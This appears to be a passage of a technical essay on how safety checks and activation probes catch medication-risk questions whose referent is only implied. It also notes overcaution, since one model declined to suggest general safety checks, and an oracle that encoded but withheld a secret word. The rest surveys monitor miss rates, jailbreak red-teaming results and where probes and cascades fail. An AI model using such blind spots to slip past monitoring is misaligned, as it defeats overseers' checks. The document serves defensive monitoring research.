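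The oracle should come from the original model, not from one of the 20 copies. An oracle made from a copy would already encode that copy's drug and might also inherit a tendency not to name it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on a Taboo model became worse at reporting that model's secret word but could still report other words. The secret word remained readable in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had encoded the word but did not report it.

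Researchers would need two more experiments to show that the model had recovered the drug in order to answer the question. In the first, they would ask the copies something unrelated, such as how to boil an egg. If the oracle could still name the drug, that would mean the extra training had left a general trace of it, as it did in the early Taboo models. In the second, they would patch the activation from a copy that had learned "warfarin" into one that had learned "paracetamol" and see whether the advice about ibuprofen changed from yes to no.

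## Where safety checks can find an unstated referent

Suppose a company adds an automatic check to its medical assistant to raise an alarm when a user asks about a dangerous combination of medicines. A user writes, "My grandmother was prescribed warfarin," and then, "Can she take it with ibuprofen?" The check should raise the alarm at the second message, but the word "warfarin" appears only in the first. Whether the check can connect the two messages depends on what the company lets it read.

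| What the check reads | If the user named warfarin earlier | If the user only described it earlier, by the Wisconsin foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message alone | "Ibuprofen" and two pronouns | The same |
| Whole conversation | The name, which the check must link to "it" | The description, so the check must also know which drug fits |
| Latest message, rewritten | The name, if the rewriter chose the right antecedent | The description, or the name if the rewriter knows it |
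| Assistant's activations | The drug at its own token, and at later tokens once the model has fetched it | The drug, once the model has inferred it |
| Written reasoning | The name, if the model wrote it down | The same |
| Reply | The name, if the reply repeats it | The name, if the reply supplies it |

A check on the question must identify the drug the user meant, and a check on the answer must also identify the drug the assistant took "it" to mean, which may be different. If the user has also mentioned a neighbour's paracetamol, a separate classifier could resolve "it" to warfarin while the assistant answers about paracetamol. Only the assistant's activations, reasoning and reply contain evidence of how it interpreted the word.

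### Text without the earlier messages

The message "Can she take it with ibuprofen?" is the same whether "it" means warfarin or vitamin C, so a safety check limited to that message must flag both cases or neither.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, tested how well a model can answer the last message of a conversation without the earlier turns. The model answered the final message of 180 English conversations three times, once with all the earlier turns, once with a summary of those turns in up to 160 words, and once with the message alone. Another model judged whether the answers differed enough from the full-conversation answers to change what the user would do. They did in 44.7% of cases with the message alone and 30.8% with the summary. The average rating for satisfying the request was 3.80 out of 4 with the full conversation, 3.78 with the summary, and 3.31 with the message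 alone.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Tannenbaum generated only one answer per version and a model can answer the same conversation in different ways. The study also excluded high-stakes medical requests. Still, a check that looks back only when a message contains a pronoun may miss messages that depend on earlier text. Among messages with few outward signs of such dependence, removing the conversation changed 31.0% of the answers.

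A safety check may not be able to identify the referent from the reply alone. "Yes, that's fine" is a reasonable answer about taking ibuprofen with paracetamol but a dangerous one about taking it with warfarin. "She shouldn't take ibuprofen with warfarin" is much more useful to the check because it shows which drug the assistant was referring to. But checking the finished reply is too late if the user has been reading it as the model generated it.

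The model's written reasoning may name the referent before the answer. If the model writes "'it' is the warfarin", an ordinary text classifier can read that line. The company could also instruct the model to list the medicines before answering. But a model can use an entity without writing it down, as it does in two-step questions, and it may write something down and then ignore it, as Gemini did with the number it had chosen. Reasoning that names warfarin is therefore good evidence that the model identified the drug, but weaker evidence that the answer depends on it.

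### Rewriting the question

Search systems have the same problem, because a search for "Can she take it with ibuprofen?" would not find pages about warfarin. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes two solutions. One is to rewrite the question so that it makes sense without the conversation. The other is to train an encoder that turns the question and the conversation into a single vector, and search with that vector.

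*Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) gives its rewriting model rules of the first kind. The model should replace pronouns with the entities they stand for, fill in omitted information, and follow the current topic when the topic changes. In the grandmother example, the rewritten question would be "Can my grandmother take warfarin with ibuprofen?" A safety classifier built for single messages can process this question without modification, and a human reviewer can read it too.

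However, the check then depends on the rewriter. Suppose the rewriter finds the right drug 90% of the time and the classifier catches 95% of dangerous questions that are fully stated. If the classifier misses the questions with the wrong drug, the two together catch 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. The rewriter's mistakes are also hard to notice afterwards, because a question that names the wrong drug, such as "Can my grandmother take paracetamol with ibuprofen?", is still clear.

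*A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025) reports another objection, that rewriting often detaches a question from its context. If the user said two messages ago that the grandmother stopped taking warfarin yesterday, the rewritten question needs that fact too, even though no pronoun refers to it. The question "And how often?" also has no single correct rewriting, since it could refer to either drug or both. A rewriter that must produce one question would hide this ambiguity, which the assistant ought to ask about.

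Tannenbaum's summaries don't show how much information rewriting loses, because the model wrote them without access to the last message. A rewriter has that message and can use it to choose which details to keep.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

The alternative is to give the classifier the whole conversation. Anthropic moved toward this in its safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", because indirect wording can weaken safeguards that judge a prompt and a reply separately. The exchange classifier first assesses the prompt, then reads the reply as the model writes it. At both stages it also sees the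 conversation so far.

Paid testers looked for weaknesses in four versions. In the table, a "serious failure" means an approach that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
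| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The failure counts are small. At the older system's rate, we would expect about four failures in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. That is better evidence for reading the whole exchange, although the researchers changed the questions and payments between rounds.

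A classifier of this kind needs training examples whose labels depend on context. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which concerns AI companions, builds such examples in pairs. It finds the first unsafe reply in a conversation, then labels the conversation safe up to the previous reply and unsafe once the unsafe one is included. A medical company could adapt this method by keeping the last message fixed and changing the drug named in the first, so that the classifier can succeed only by linking the two messages.

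Rereading a long conversation at every turn takes a lot of compute. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes keeping a compact record of the session and updating it as the conversation proceeds. The record covers signs of risk, such as how far the subject has drifted and what has been disclosed. It isn't designed to list who takes which medicine, which a check on the grandmother would need.

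Access to the whole conversation also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong et al., 2026) contains 195 everyday conversations with images, in which a harmless-looking request is dangerous because of something earlier. In one, the user prepares raw chicken on a board and later wants to cut tomatoes on it, without mentioning washing it. Other tasks involve managing medication. Sixteen models received the complete conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 handled the risk properly in 92.65% of them and GPT-6 Sol in 92.48%, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 55.04% and the small Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in 2.91%.

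Putting all the user's messages into one request had effects ranging from a gain of 6.5 percentage points to a loss of 10.8, which suggests that the models' main difficulty isn't that the relevant fact lies in an earlier turn. Poor vision explains part of the difficulty, since 14 of the 16 models did better when written descriptions replaced the images. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first but was also the judge, so its ranking calls for some caution. Still, the spread between models is far too large to come from the judging, and it matters for anyone choosing a model to read conversations for a safety check.

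*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes a related lapse, in which a model may refuse an unsafe request but then treat an ambiguous follow-up as a new, harmless question. The model has to apply the risk it already recognised to the next message, even when that message leaves the subject out.

### Probes built for monitoring

A monitoring probe reads activations that the assistant has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and doctor-patient conversations. The average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly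 chosen low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5.

A probe with such a score can still be weak in practice. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best text-reading model caught 55%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them at those rates and raise about 1,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter, which passes flagged conversations to a check that needs more compute.

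"High-stakes" is also a much broader category than "dangerous combination of medicines". A question about an elderly relative's prescription is high-stakes whichever drug "it" stands for. The probe could therefore classify the grandmother's conversation correctly without any information about the referent.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared ways of combining evidence from many tokens. They worked with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and prompts about biological weapons. Averaging over the whole prompt did worse than a separate classifier with 0.6% of the assistant's computing cost, because a short dangerous passage disappears in a long text. They got better results from a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens:

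$$\text{EMA}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, and the final score is the highest value the running average reaches. If ten consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 0.9 and all others score 0.1, the plain average is 0.108, but the running average reaches about 0.9. This probe's performance fell between those of two separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the assistant. A "suffix probe" did about as well. It adds a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads only the last token. The study covered prompts but not replies, and nobody had yet tried to defeat these monitors.

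In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since used their findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The table gives some of the paper's results for single short prompts and for conversations with several turns.

| Check | Short attacks missed (%) | Multi-turn attacks missed (%) | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged (%) |
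|---|---|---|---|
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.58 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58 | 13.51 | 19.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 16.01 | 20.85 | 13.11 |

The chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe missed nearly twice as many of the multi-turn ones. The linear probe with the running average missed very few, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations, all of which were about computer security. Kramár and colleagues say their work doesn't fully address multi-turn data, even though they trained the probes on some of it.

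These conversations start harmless or ambiguous and become openly malicious, so the later messages usually reveal the purpose. A question like "Can she take it with ibuprofen?" never becomes explicit. The miss rate for such questions could be higher, but the scores don't show whether it is.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, designed a probe specifically for conversations. Their assistant had access to private records, and some users tried over many turns to get details that the assistant should not give them. Instead of the activation after each message, their probe scores the change since the previous message, and then adds up the scores. If $a_k$ is the activation after message $k$ and $w$ the direction learned by the probe, the total is

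$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} w \cdot (a_k - a_{k-1}) = w \cdot (a_t - a_0)$$

Adding up the successive changes in activation along $w$ gives only the difference between the last value and the first, because the intermediate values cancel. For example, if the values are 1, 3, 2.5 and 6, the changes are 2, −0.5 and 3.5, which add up to 5, the same as 6 − 1. So if the model hasn't carried "warfarin" forward to the token where the probe reads, adding up the changes will not recover it.

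The probe caught every test attack, while Llama Guard 4, a text classifier from Meta, missed 65% of them and flagged every harmless conversation. This is weak evidence about text versus activations in general, because Das and Fioretto trained their probe on conversations of the same kind, whereas Llama Guard was built to detect general categories of harm and received the privacy rules only as instructions. Another text-based system missed 2.5% of the attacks, but it also stopped the assistant from completing harmless tasks. The main experiment used only 80 conversations, half of them for training.

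*AERIC* (2026) moves the probe to the reply. It concerns dialogue in which the harm is implicit, such as advice that sounds supportive but is unsafe given what the other person has said. As the model writes each token, the monitor computes

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

where $f_t$ estimates whether harmful text is about to begin and $c_t$ whether the reply is still safe and supportive. The term $r_t$ comes from the difference between the current activation and a summary of the prompt's activations, and measures whether the reply is drifting in an unsafe direction for that prompt. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the last two scores.

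On DiaSafety, a test set in which safety often depends on context, the AERIC monitor reached an AUROC of 0.714 with Qwen3-8B, while a text classifier that also works token by token reached 0.683. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and the text classifier was slightly ahead on a second measure. AERIC has a clearer advantage in speed, since it slowed generation by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for the text classifier. At an AUROC of 0.714, the monitor still ranks a safe reply as riskier than an unsafe one in more than a quarter of comparisons. Both probes and text classifiers still seem to have difficulty detecting harm that depends on context.

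### Which tokens and layers to read

None of these probe studies followed an unstated referent through the model. The advice on placement below is an inference from the retrieval experiments and has not been tested.

Suppose the user writes, "My grandmother takes warfarin and my grandfather takes paracetamol," and then asks either "Can she take ibuprofen?" or "Can he take ibuprofen?" The check should flag the question about her but normally not the one about him. Because a transformer processes text from left to right, every activation before the pronoun is identical in the two conversations, so no probe that reads only those tokens can distinguish them.

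A probe that adds up scores over all tokens has the same problem if each score reflects only the local word. If "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" score 2 each and every other token scores 0, both conversations total 4. The totals can differ only if the model has carried information about the right person's drug to the pronoun or a later token, and the probe reads it there. The vector at "warfarin" still helps to show that the drug is present, much as propositional probes read each fact at its own token, but it cannot show that the question is about that drug.

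What a probe can find also depends on which layer it reads. In the lookback experiments with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the final token held only a pointer to the answer until layer 56, and the answer itself after that. McKenzie and colleagues probed layer 31 of 80 in a later Llama model of the same size. If the two models form the answer at similar layers, a probe at layer 31 would read the final token before it holds the answer.

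McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe on the last token performed consistently badly. Late retrieval may have contributed, but they give the simpler explanation that evidence of high stakes is often spread over the whole conversation. Probes that combined all the tokens did best.

The suffix probe also reads a single final token, and it did well. The difference fits the finding that models often work out an entity's current state only when a question calls for it. After "She stopped the warfarin yesterday", the model may not have updated any list of the grandmother's medicines. Adding a question such as "Does this conversation involve a dangerous combination of medicines?" prompts it to retrieve and combine the relevant facts. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models and looked for different things. A suffix also shows what the model can recover when asked,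 which may not be what it used in its reply to the user. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that the suffix adds about 3% to the assistant's computation.

Another way to avoid choosing the wrong layer is to read several. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe trained on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. About 1.4% of the attacks in a fixed collection got past it, and probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse. Additional layers provide more information of every kind, so this doesn't prove that the improvement came from detecting referents that appear only in later layers.

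Some evidence suggests that the choice of layer often matters little. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in early experiments that linear probes worked well right up to the last layer, and Das and Fioretto's probes were close to 100% accurate on single prompts at all but the first few layers. But those prompts state their subject, so a model can represent it early and keep that information. When a prompt uses "it" instead, the model first has to retrieve the referent.

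Attention heads retrieve the unstated referent, so their output is an obvious place to look for it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on the output of the attention heads or the feed-forward networks did better than probes on the residual stream. The tests concerned chemical and biological weapons and were not designed to isolate references, so the result is only suggestive.

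Training has to allow for the delay, too. The label "dangerous" belongs to the grandmother's whole conversation, but at the end of the first message nothing dangerous has happened. If training pushed the probe to raise an alarm there, it would learn to react to every mention of warfarin. The researchers behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoid this by weighting each position $t$ in the training text according to the probe's own smoothed score $\bar z_t$:

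$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. Nearly all the training signal comes from the position where the danger becomes apparent, and the probe can score the earlier ones as harmless without a penalty.

For the grandmother's question, these points favour reading activations in the middle and later layers, from "she" through the end of the message and the marker that opens the reply. Activation oracles also did best at finding a secret word when they read that marker. If the user has only described the drug, the model must work out which drug it is as well as retrieve the name, so the name may appear even later.

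### Keywords, false alarms and cost

A probe may respond to particular words instead of what the conversation means. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when they removed the word "emergency". A medical probe could learn to react to "warfarin" wherever it appears. It would then flag the grandmother's question correctly, but it would also flag a student's question about how the drug got its name.

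He, Sel and colleagues attribute many false alarms to this tendency, especially when experts use technical terms for legitimate work. Their method averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that one isolated peak counts for less, and it penalises uneven scores in harmless training examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 35.55% more harmful conversations, in relative terms, than the earlier method. However, because the windows overlap, a single token can fall within as many as 16 of them, so one very high score could in principle still raise all eight.

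A probe that requires sustained evidence could miss questions with unstated referents. A long request for dangerous instructions contains evidence in many places, but "Can she take it with ibuprofen?" is only a few tokens long, and the evidence about what "it" refers to may be strong at only one or two of them.

Text classifiers also raise false alarms. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* blocked 3.4% of chemistry questions similar to those of real users, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. In medicine, an unnecessary refusal can itself cause harm, for instance if a carer gives up on the assistant and guesses. *MTMCS-Bench* includes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 declined to suggest even general safety checks because it could not see enough in an image.

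Probes are also sensitive to changes in the data. Das and Fioretto trained one on general harmful requests and applied it to their privacy conversations, where its accuracy did not exceed 65% at any layer. The directions for privacy violations in two different scenarios were almost perpendicular, so a probe for dangerous medicines would probably need medical examples. Further training of the assistant can also shift the directions, so Das and Fioretto advise retraining the probe afterwards. Retraining needs little data. McKenzie and colleagues saw an improvement from as few as 32 examples of the conversations the probe would monitor.

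A probe can fail on a long conversation. In the Gemini study, the linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long texts, while the chosen probe, trained only on shorter texts, missed 3%. If the user mentioned warfarin fifty messages ago, how the probe combines its scores may matter as much as which layer it reads.

When the name appears somewhere in the conversation, a capable model that reads the full text has the information it needs to identify the referent, and a person can examine the model's output more easily than a probe's score. The main argument against using such a model every time is the compute it requires. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe uses about a million times less compute than comparable text models. They leave open whether activations can reveal any danger that text cannot. The assistant's own interpretation of "it" is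 a plausible example, at least until the reply reveals that interpretation.

Most of these researchers combine the two methods. The latest system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* runs a probe on everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and then averages the two scores. Kramár and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe is uncertain, which gave fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these error rates is wide. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the total as

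$$\text{cost} = \text{cost of probe} + f \times \text{cost of text classifier}$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless conversations that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% of the assistant's computation and the text classifier 25%, passing on 5% of conversations costs 1.35%.

This arrangement is particularly weak at handling unstated referents because the text classifier never receives a conversation that the probe has confidently classified as harmless. If the probe reads a layer too early to represent what "it" means, a better text classifier won't help. A medical company could lower the threshold so that the probe passes on nearly every conversation about taking a medicine. With $f$ at 20%, the overhead would be 5.1%. The probe would only have to recognise the subject, and the text classifier would work out which drug the user meant.
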